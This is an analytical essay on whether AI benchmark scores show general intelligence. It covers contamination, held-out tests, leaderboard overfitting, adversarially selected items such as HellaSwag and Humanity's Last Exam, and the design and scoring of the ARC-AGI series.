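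A right answer can be good evidence of how a model produced it, though not proof. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to solve a famous riddle by reasoning or by reciting a memorised answer. A right answer doesct change those odds, because both kinds of model would give it. The tester then alters the riddle so that the memorised answer is wrong. If a reasoning model would solve the new version 80% of the time and a reciting model 10% of the time, a right answer makes reasoning eight times as likely as recitation. Roitblat accepts that carefully designed experiments could test whether a competence is general, so the objection applies mainly to conclusions drawn from a score alone.

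The tester can only compare explanations that somebody has thought of. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* makes this point with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each is also "grue", which means green if someone examines it before a certain date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, but they imply different colors for an emerald first examined after that date. Similarly, a high score on a legal benchmark might show general legal reasoning, or only an ability to answer questions about a text the tester supplies. More questions of the same type won't distinguish the two, but asking the model to find the relevant law itself would.

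A more basic reply to Roitblat is that the method doesn't matter. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by the rewards an agent earns, however it earns them. Planes fly without flapping their wings. Beger and colleagues likewise say that a rule isn't incorrect just because it is unintended. Roitblat partly agrees. He accepts that a general intelligence need not solve problems as people do, and that nobody much cares how a computer plays chess or finds cancer in an X-ray, as long as it does so well.

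The method a system uses to reach a right answer often determines what else it can do. In Roitblat's example, the problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover a 64-square chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the two missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't fit. Both methods give the right answer, but on a larger board the computer has to search again, while the person can answer at once.

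Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network of about 18 million parameters only on their own puzzles. It got 18% of the test grids right with three examples of each rule and 77% with 24, which was more than any of the reasoning models got with three. The comparison is uneven because the network had more examples, but it shows that a system can do well on these puzzles without being able to do anything else. Legg and Hutter would not call the network generally intelligent, since it would earn almost no reward in other environments.

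Both sides therefore have reason to care about how a system gets its answers. If intelligence is performance across many tasks, a benchmark tests only a few of them, and knowing the system's method helps to predict how it will do on the rest. A strange method counts in a system's favour if it keeps working when the problems change, and against it if it depends on something like how the colours are numbered. The two sides would still disagree about a system that performed well at everything by a method nobody would recognise as thinking. Legg and Hutter's definition would count that system as intelligent, but Roitblat holds that "intelligence is not behavior", so on his view good performance could not prove it.

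## Can hidden or newly written tasks make a score trustworthy?

A model that has memorised the answers to a test can score as well as one that works them out. A tester can tell the two apart by using problems that neither has seen, either by keeping the test secret or by writing new items. These precautions can show that a model is good at a certain kind of problem, but not whether that kind of problem requires intelligence.

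### How a public test loses its meaning

Language models learn from huge collections of internet text, so a benchmark published online can end up in the training data along with its answers. Researchers call it contamination when training data contains test items or close copies of them. This can happen unintentionally. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that models were already trained on the items.

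A developer can also train a model on text that resembles a test without copying any of it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes training a simple program to recognise the tenth of documents most similar to benchmark examples, then using it to choose the training text. The resulting models did better on the benchmarks. They may really have learned something, as a student does from past exam papers. But people treat a benchmark score as a sign of how a model will do on many other tasks, for which it has had no such preparation.

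Repeated tuning also makes a score less trustworthy, though more slowly. A developer changes the model, checks the benchmark score, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. After hundreds of rounds, some of the changes kept will just happen to suit those particular items. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) warns that a team's score can keep improving while the model's true performance does not. This can happen even if the items are secret, as long as the developer sees the scores.

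### What a held-out set can show

A held-out set contains test items withheld from developers so that they cannot train or tune a system on them. Suppose a model scores 90% on a public test and 89% on hidden items of the same kind and difficulty. Memorised answers can then explain very little of its public score. If it scores 60% on the hidden items instead, the public score was badly misleading.

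Neither result shows that the items measure intelligence. Deep Blue would have played just as well from unpublished chess positions. In Kane's terms, a held-out set supports generalisation to similar problems, but not extrapolation to different ones. Raji and colleagues' objection to GLUE would be just as strong if all its items had been secret.

### The statistics of reusing a test

Even a secret test gives only an estimate of how a model would do on all items of the same kind. If the items are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. For one model, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of items. For several models, the union bound says that the chance of at least one large error is no more than the sum of the separate chances. With k submissions, this gives

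P(at least one error larger than ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2nε²).

For 1,000 items and 100 submissions, setting the right-hand side to .05 gives ε = √(ln 4,000 / 2,000) = .064. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that all 100 scores are within about 6 percentage points of their true values. This margin grows slowly with the number of submissions, from 4.3 points for one submission to 8 points for 10,000.

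This guarantee requires the developers to fix all the submissions in advance. To see why, imagine a competitor who knows none of the answers to a test of 1,000 true-or-false questions.

1. The competitor submits 100 random answer sheets, and nearly all of them score between 47% and 53%.
2. The competitor reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%. All the sheets are now at or slightly above 50%, with an average of about 51.3%.
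3. For each question, the competitor takes a majority vote of the 100 sheets and submits the result.

The final sheet scores about 60%, because many slight advantages add up. On new questions the competitor would still score 50%, so the error is 10 points, well over the limit for submissions fixed in advance. With 1,000 random sheets, the final score would be about 79%. The limit doesn't hold here because the competitor used the earlier scores to build the last sheet, so the 1,000 questions are no longer a fresh test of it. A developer who keeps every change that raises a benchmark score does a milder version of the same thing.

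One solution is for the leaderboard to reveal less. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed updating a team's score only when a submission beats its previous best by a set margin. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, justifies this by arguing that researchers only care whether they have improved on the best result so far. With a margin of five points, almost none of the random sheets after the first would produce a new score, so the guesser would have nothing to combine. The method limits the harm from tuning, but it doesn't help when a model has trained on the items.

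In practice, tuning has often done less damage than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where teams could check their progress repeatedly against one set of data but organisers decided the final ranking on another. It compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, which means fitting a model to the particular items in a test. One reason is that most competitors try to solve the problem instead of extracting the answers. Another is that their models are alike. If two models give the same answer to 95% of the items, testing both reveals little more than testing one. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are very similar, and that a test set can therefore be reused more times before models overfit to it.

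### Two attempts to repeat a famous test

The most direct way to check an old benchmark is to build it again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs for ImageNet, which researchers had been competing on for almost a decade. They took the images from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave the labellers the same instructions. Every model scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, ImageNetV2, with the best model falling from 83% to 72%. Chance could explain only about one point of each drop.

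Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, which suggests that a decade of tuning did not cause the drop, since the later models had been through more of it. A model's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so models that had scored 70% and 80% would now score about 58% and 69%. The order of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest ones. The progress was therefore real, although the scores depended heavily on small decisions about which photographs to include.

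Results for language models were more mixed. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the old one by the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

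Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems word for word tended to have larger drops (a correlation of about .6), which suggests that they had partly memorised the benchmark. But even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 6% lower and still solved over half of them.

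The scores of the most capable models of the time barely dropped. Their developers may have removed the test problems from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only one of Mistral's models whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

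### Benchmarks withdrawn in 2026

Contamination affected later models even though they were highly capable. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 faults from real open-source software. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, then automatic tests hidden from the model check the result. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, and AI companies routinely reported scores on it until OpenAI stopped in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons for stopping.

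To test whether models had already seen the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

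The other reason was bad scoring. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. Contamination makes such faults more misleading, because a model trained on the original fix can reproduce the name, while a model that programs better but wasn't trained on the fix fails.

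OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which contamination was rarer. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If that estimate is right, sound tasks account for at most 70 points of the top score, and at least ten points came from broken ones. Replacing the old tasks had reduced contamination but not bad scoring.

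### What each remedy costs

#### Keeping the items private

A private test is the best protection against accidental contamination, and some of the ARC puzzle sets are private for this reason. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the items. Three experts reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but a later audit found many faults. If the tasks had been secret, only their owner could have found the faults.

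A private test isn't entirely private either. To test a company's model, outsiders usually have to send it the questions through an API, the connection that lets other software use the model, so the company then has the questions. Zhang and colleagues thought companies don't usually train on such data, but kept some extra problems back in case GSM1k leaked this way. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. A delayed release like this lets others inspect the problems after most of the testing is done.

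Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, doubt that keeping a benchmark private keeps it useful for longer. They studied 60 language benchmarks and judged 29 highly saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close to separate reliably. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. However, only four of the 60 were private, so the study could have detected only a very large difference. Models can also saturate a benchmark by getting better at its tasks without having seen the test items, so this result is weak evidence about whether secrecy prevents contamination.

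Their measure of saturation is also unusually strict about when two models really differ, because it treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had only 100. If two models scored near 90% on such a test, 2.5 points apart, the measure would count them as too close to separate, although ordinary statistics would put the gap at almost six standard errors.

#### Writing new items regularly

New items are useful only until they reach the training data, so someone has to keep writing them. This takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205. Changing the items also makes scores from different years hard to compare. ImageNetV2 shows that even a careful copy of a test can be more than ten points harder, so a drop in scores after a refresh may be due to harder items rather than worse models. Testing old models on the new items helps to separate these explanations.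 Zhang and colleagues tested two models that could not have trained on GSM8K, and both did about equally well on the old and new problems.

Some designers write each new round of items so that the current best model fails them. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

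#### Generating items with a program

A program can produce a new problem for every test, which makes memorising answers pointless. But Zhang and colleagues object that such programs usually change only the numbers in a problem, and so cover a tiny part of what a person could ask. A model can also learn to solve only one program's puzzles, as a small network trained by Mondorf and colleagues did. Generated problems can therefore show that a model has learned a rule and not just memorised answers, but they test only the kinds of problem the program can produce.

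#### Not setting the questions in advance

AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes replacing the fixed list of items with a "Turing-AGI Test". It is named after Alan Turing's test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Ng complains that programs in a competition based on Turing's test fooled judges partly by imitating human typing errors.

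In Ng's version, a judge designs several days of work that someone could do at a computer with internet access. For example, the system might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Neither the system nor the person knows the task beforehand, so developers can't tune for it and would have to prepare the system for remote work in general. That general ability is close to what Ng thinks the public means by AGI.

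Each test takes days and covers only one job. A system that could pass only 74% of such tests would still have a 5% chance of passing ten in a row, so a convincing result would need many judges and many jobs. Some judges would also set harder tasks than others. If one system passed with a lenient judge and another failed with a strict one, nobody could tell which was better unless both had also attempted the same tasks. And once judges reuse a task, developers can prepare for it.

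### Do rankings survive better than scores?

Moritz Hardt, who helped invent the Ladder, has written a book on why benchmarks worked in the past and how to repair them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview with him, sums up his view as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He expands on this in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms. Researchers broke the statistical rules by putting test sets online and competing on them for years, yet the field made real progress. He thinks this is because researchers mostly used benchmarks to compare models, and rankings stay reliable even when the scores themselves aren't.

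ImageNetV2 supports him, since every model's score fell but the ranking hardly changed. A more extreme experiment with ImageNot, a dataset of messy web images built to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible, also supports him. Researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet.

Hardt argues that language models have weakened this defence, because nobody outside the company that built a model knows what it was trained on. An error that affects all models equally doesn't change their ranking. If model A would truly score 80% and model B 75%, making the test ten points easier leaves A ahead. But if only B has practised on similar problems, and this raises its score by eight points, B moves ahead. Hardt compares B to a weaker student who crammed for the exam.

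His remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data just before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tested a version that needs no separate training data. Models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, when the researchers tested them directly, and much more consistently after this training. This is good evidence that unequal practice had distorted the original rankings. However, the method requires training each model, which companies don't always allow. It also measures what a model can do after practice rather than how little practice it needs, which is what matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

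Combining many benchmarks into one ranking also lets the addition of weak models change which model leads, even when the leading models themselves stay the same. Suppose model A beats model B on two benchmarks and B beats A on a third, so A has the better average rank. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two benchmarks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's stay at 2, 2 and 1, so B takes the lead. Hardt says that greater variety among the tasks necessarily makes a combined ranking more sensitive to such irrelevant changes. He also sees no easy way to grade models that are better than their graders. When a new model is at least as good as the model judging it, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of answers with reliable human labels would.

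Even a perfectly stable ranking would answer only some questions about AGI. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to show which direction is better, and using it as a certificate that a system has reached some level. Hardt's evidence mainly supports the first use, which is enough for a developer choosing between two training methods. But a claim that a system matches "a well-educated adult", as Hendrycks and colleagues require, depends on the level of its scores, and score levels changed when researchers rebuilt ImageNet. A reliable ranking can also lead away from general intelligence. Chess programs could be ranked very reliably, but choosing the best one each year would have led to Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

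## Do tasks selected because AI fails them measure intelligence?

Even a secret test can't distinguish between models that all get nearly everything right. Many designers therefore try out candidate items on existing models and keep the ones the models get wrong. This method, called adversarial selection, guarantees that a test is difficult, at least at first, but not that it measures intelligence. For example, early language models often failed to multiply two five-digit numbers, which a pocket calculator can do.

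### Filtering items automatically

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) used a program to select its items. Each item describes the start of an event, such as a woman chasing a dog around outside to give it a bath, and offers four possible endings. On SWAG, an earlier test of this kind, people scored 88%, and Google's language model BERT soon reached 86.7%.

To find out how BERT chose the right endings, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested it on the endings alone, without the openings. It still chose correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A simple language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had mostly learned to recognise that model's style.

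They then built HellaSwag to remove such clues.

1. A better language model writes many wrong endings for each opening.
2. The researchers split the items at random into two parts and train BERT on the first part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the second part, they replace the wrong endings that BERT spots easily with others from the pool.
4. They repeat this with new splits until BERT's accuracy stops falling. People then remove any "wrong" endings that seem realistic.

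People scored 95.6% on the finished test, and the largest version of BERT scored 47.3%. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

### Writing items until a model fails

People can also select the tasks. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), paid writers read a short passage and had to write a statement that the passage made definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They kept trying until an AI model misjudged a statement or they ran out of attempts, and other people checked the results. For example, one passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The model wrongly classified as correct the statement that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat.

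The writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and versions of a stronger model, RoBERTa, in the next two. The table compares the two models after the same basic training. Guessing would score 33%.

| | Ordinary test | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

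RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on the ordinary test but lower on both rounds aimed at RoBERTa. Anyone who saw only those rounds would have wrongly ranked BERT above RoBERTa.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this procedure into a public website where people could try to fool models on four tasks, including answering questions and detecting hate speech. They reported that GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models, did barely better than chance on Adversarial NLI.

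### How selection distorts a comparison

Suppose models A and B each solve 80% of 1,000 items, and their errors are independent, so B is as likely to solve the items A missed as the ones A solved. A designer then keeps only the 200 items that A missed. A scores 0% on the new test, while B solves 160 items and scores 80%. The two models are equally able, but their scores on the new test differ by 80 points.

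Real models often make the same mistakes. If B misses 120 of the 200 items that A missed, it solves the other 80 and scores 40%. If it misses the same 200 items as A, it also scores 0%. B's score on the filtered test therefore depends on how much its errors overlap with A's, even though its ability is the same in both cases.

Now add model C, which solves only half of the 1,000 items but whose errors are independent of A's.

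| Model | Score on all 1,000 items | Items missed by both it and A | Score on the 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| B, with independent errors | 80% | 40 | 80% |
| B, with overlapping errors | 80% | 120 | 40% |
| C, with independent errors | 50% | 100 | 50% |

C beats the version of B whose errors overlap with A's, although it is much the weaker model.

HellaSwag used BERT to filter its items, but the resulting items were hard for the models of 2019 in general. BERT still scored higher than every other model tested, and one older system that had scored 59% on SWAG fell to 33.3% on HellaSwag.

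Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the bias more systematically. They filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 models in turn and ranked all the models on the examples that remained. Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, as in HellaSwag. But a model usually dropped several places in the ranking on the test it had been used to filter, and none ever rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Some of that instability was noise. On one dataset, every model scored between about 35% and 45% after filtering with the strongest model, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

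Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more of the items on which human labellers had disagreed. A simple calculation shows why this is likely. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items have the wrong answer in the key, and that a model solves 90% of the 950 sound items. It fails 95 sound items and is marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones. A designer who keeps only the model's failures has 145 items, of which 34% are faulty, compared with 5% at the start. Adversarial selection therefore needs much more careful checking than ordinary test writing, because it concentrates errors in the answer key. Phang and colleagues point out that disagreement can also mean that an item is ambiguous or just difficult, but scoring such an item against a single right answer is still misleading.

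### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient to create a useful benchmark". Their main objection is that a new model can get the top score by making different errors from the filter model, whose failures were used to select the test items, without making fewer errors. The test leaves out the items that would expose the new model's own errors because the filter model solved them. A developer could even exploit this by avoiding the text that the filter model trained on, so that the two models are less likely to make the same mistakes. A high score would then measure how much the new model differs from the filter model.

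Filtering can also remove whole skills from a test. Imagine a reading test in which 900 items require ordinary vocabulary and 100 depend on understanding words like "not" and "unless". If the filter model gets every vocabulary item right and every negation item wrong, only the negation items remain. A system that understands negation but lacks ordinary vocabulary could then get full marks, so the filtered test has lost its content validity as a test of reading.

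Kiela and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest using several models with different designs as opponents, and testing new models on every earlier round and on ordinary tests. Several opponents would reduce the bias, since an item would have to exploit a weakness they all share. But nobody can include models that don't exist yet, as Kiela and colleagues admit, and more opponents would not remove the faulty items. The advice to keep the ordinary tests is better, because those tests cover the skills that the filter removed.

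Bowman and Dahl suggest a competition that compares how hard it is to find valid items that defeat each of several systems. This treats the systems equally, because each is tested for its own weaknesses. Adversarial NLI reported a similar measure, the share of statements written by people that led to confirmed model errors. This share was about 18% in the first round, and for passages from Wikipedia it fell to 8% in the second round and 7% in the third. Unlike a score on the surviving items, these rates also count the attempts that the model got right, so they are better evidence that the models had improved.

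### What a failure can show

Tasks selected because AI fails them are a biased sample, which makes them a bad way to estimate average performance, but they can still be a good way to test a general claim. The best way to test the claim that all swans are white is to look where black swans are most likely to live. A claim that a system is generally intelligent covers an enormous range of tasks, most of them untested, and a failure shows where the claim is weakest. Kiela and colleagues add the practical point that if a system does critical work, people need to know how it behaves in the worst case and not just on average.

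A failure is most useful once somebody works out what caused it. One writer for Adversarial NLI fooled the model with a sentence saying that someone "laid waste to" a journalist who, according to the passage, had been assassinated. The writer guessed that the model didn't know the phrase, which is easy to check with more idioms. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) did similar work on a larger scale, labelling items by the type of inference they required to see which types were hardest for models. Testers can then check these suspected weaknesses with items that weren't selected because models failed them.

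This defence doesn't justify the usual way of reporting such tests, which is as a score. A test can show that a model fails at idioms, but a score of 5% mostly reflects how the designer chose the items. Nor does every failure count against general intelligence. A designer could collect optical illusions and memory errors until people scored close to zero and a simple program might outscore them, but this wouldn't show that people lack general intelligence. A failure matters when a generally intelligent system should be able to do the task, and deciding that again requires a definition of general intelligence.

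### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of this kind, is extremely hard for people too. Its 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 experts, with $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Others cover graduate-level mathematics or the pronunciation of biblical Hebrew.

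Before submitting a question, contributors tested it on several models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question qualified for review only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could qualify even if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. The team logged over 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions qualified and went to human reviewers, who reduced the number further.

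When Humanity's Last Exam was released, models scored between 2.7% and 13.4% on it. Phan and colleagues say these low scores are "partially by design". The models on the panel that screened the questions scored above zero only because models can guess and don't always give the same answer twice. The scores are also a poor guide to how models did on expert questions in general, since more than four in five attempts to write a question that would get past the panel failed.

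The selection seems to have lowered other models' scores almost as much as those of the models on the panel. Grok 2, which was not on the panel, scored 3.0%, between panel members GPT-4o (2.7%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.1%). It should have scored far higher if its errors had been independent of theirs, so the questions were hard for that whole generation of models. The highest scorer, o3-mini, was also outside the panel, and the filter may have given it some advantage over o1. But its lead was largest in mathematics, and it did worse than o1 in the humanities, so a difference in skills probably explains part of the lead.

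Faulty questions are a more serious problem. Reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, and a later audit estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the published answers. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%. Some of the disputed answers may be right, but differences between models' scores near the top of the scale will be hard to interpret.

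Scores have risen quickly. By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had the best score, 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, which puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. By November, the testing company Artificial Analysis was using a version called HLE-Diamond, on which Claude Fable 5.2 came first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Much of the rise must be real progress, because the questions are difficult and the answers are hard to guess. But the rise exaggerates progress, because selecting questions that AI failed pushed the starting scores towards zero. In the worked example, replacing A with an equally able model raised the score from 0% to 80%.

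Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers but would not alone suggest AGI. A later Live Science headline still suggested that a top score might point to the first signs of AGI.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked instead for questions that are easy for people, a rule similar to the one the ARC-AGI puzzles follow. The exam, which Google published on 24 November 2026, has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One task is to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

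Its filter was much weaker than that of Humanity's Last Exam. The designers tried each original question four times on each of five models, and kept it if any of the 20 attempts failed. A question that every model gets right 97% of the time would pass this filter 46% of the time, because 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.46. They also required failures to be surprising, or in their words to have "shock value". Because the questions were selected for such failures, the exam's error rates don't show how often models fail at everyday questions in general.

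Even so, the five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants of the same question. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Some fall was inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The consistency score matters most to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, since a rare mistake becomes likely over many repetitions.

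All five models solved every group of questions at least once, so they could do these tasks, but not reliably. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text. That percentage depends partly on how many visual questions the exam contains, and selecting questions that models fail will favour visual ones if models are weak at perception. The small benefit from extra reasoning is better evidence that perception is the problem. Weak perception is a serious gap under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but under OpenAI's it matters only as far as paid work depends on it.

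### Moving the goalposts or correcting a mistake?

Models have now solved many tests that people designed to be hard for them. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google launched the exam alongside a competition with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that still defeat the best models. To people impressed by AI's progress, this continual search for tasks that AI fails can look like a search for excuses to dismiss that progress. Nie and colleagues even advertised their test as a "moving post".

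But critics who drop a test may be correcting a mistake, as with chess, if they have evidence besides the machine's success. Zellers and colleagues had such evidence. If BERT could answer most SWAG items without reading the openings, SWAG did not require understanding what was happening in them. That conclusion did not depend on anyone building a harder test.

A low score on the replacement test is weaker evidence. After training on SWAG, BERT scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, but Zellers and colleagues had chosen HellaSwag's wrong endings because they fooled BERT, so its score would have fallen even if it had learned something general. Critics who cite each new adversarial test as proof that AI still lacks understanding overlook this selection, which guarantees a low first score for any model that makes mistakes.

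Critics can also protect themselves by saying beforehand what would change their minds. Zellers and colleagues did this by saying they would call the underlying task solved once nobody could build a new version that people find easy and models find hard. This standard stays the same when individual tests are replaced. Taken literally, it is too strict, because any system that makes mistakes, people included, will fail some test built by a determined opponent. A fairer version would depend on how much searching it takes to find items that most people get right and a model gets wrong, and on whether those failures have anything important in common.

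By that standard, the goal is getting closer. In 2019, paid writers with no special training could fool a leading model within a few attempts. In 2026, researchers kept any question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in 20 tries, but the best models released since then got nearly all of them right. If such searches eventually found almost no questions that models get wrong, critics could no longer say that models fail at things people find easy. They could still doubt that models can do long or open-ended work, because these methods select short questions with answers that are quick to check.

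## What has the ARC-AGI series shown about testing a theory of intelligence?

Like Humanity's First Exam, the ARC-AGI tests consist of tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. But Chollet derived them from his definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and they are the fullest attempt so far to build an intelligence test for machines from a theory. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series and holds yearly competitions based on it.

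### From puzzles to games

In ARC-AGI-1, the original set of ARC puzzles released in 2019, the solver infers a rule from examples on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, often with several steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

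ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, figure out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Each environment has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas learned earlier.

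Prior knowledge counts against a system in Chollet's formula, so a fair comparison requires test-takers to start with similar knowledge. The designers therefore let tasks rely only on the "core knowledge" that people seem to be born with, as Chollet proposed. For the games, this includes simple physics, such as falling and bouncing, but excludes letters, numerals, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go".

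The games don't quite meet this standard. In ls20, one of the public environments, the player has three lives, which is a video game convention rather than something a child is born knowing. Adults who have played such games have an advantage over those who haven't. Language models have also read a lot about video games, so it is hard to say whether the convention favours people or models.

Each environment must also differ from the others, and the designers check this in a way that resembles the theory's use of program length. They ask whether one program could solve two environments and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions take 100 lines each, a joint program of 100 lines or fewer means the environments are probably too similar.

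### What "humans can solve 100%" means

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers recruited over 400 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved.

ARC-AGI-3 has a similar rule. Ten people tried each environment without training, and it qualified only if at least two of them independently completed every level. Across all 414 candidate environments, 486 people made 2,893 attempts, with a median length of 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize says on this basis that humans can solve 100% of the environments, which is true of people as a group but doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. If only one person in ten could solve an environment, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of its ten testers would succeed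 and it would qualify. Many environments had six or more people solve them, well above the minimum.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

In ARC-AGI-3, the number of actions a player takes stands in for the experience in Chollet's formula. For each level, the designers rank the people who finished it by how many actions they took, and use the middle one as the human baseline. (With an even number of finishers, they use the slower of the middle two.) If h is that person's number of actions and a is the AI system's, then

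level score = min(1.15, h/a)².

A system that matches the baseline scores 1, one that takes twice as many actions scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01. An unsolved level scores 0. The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The score for an environment is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. Later levels count for more because the first is a tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by chance.

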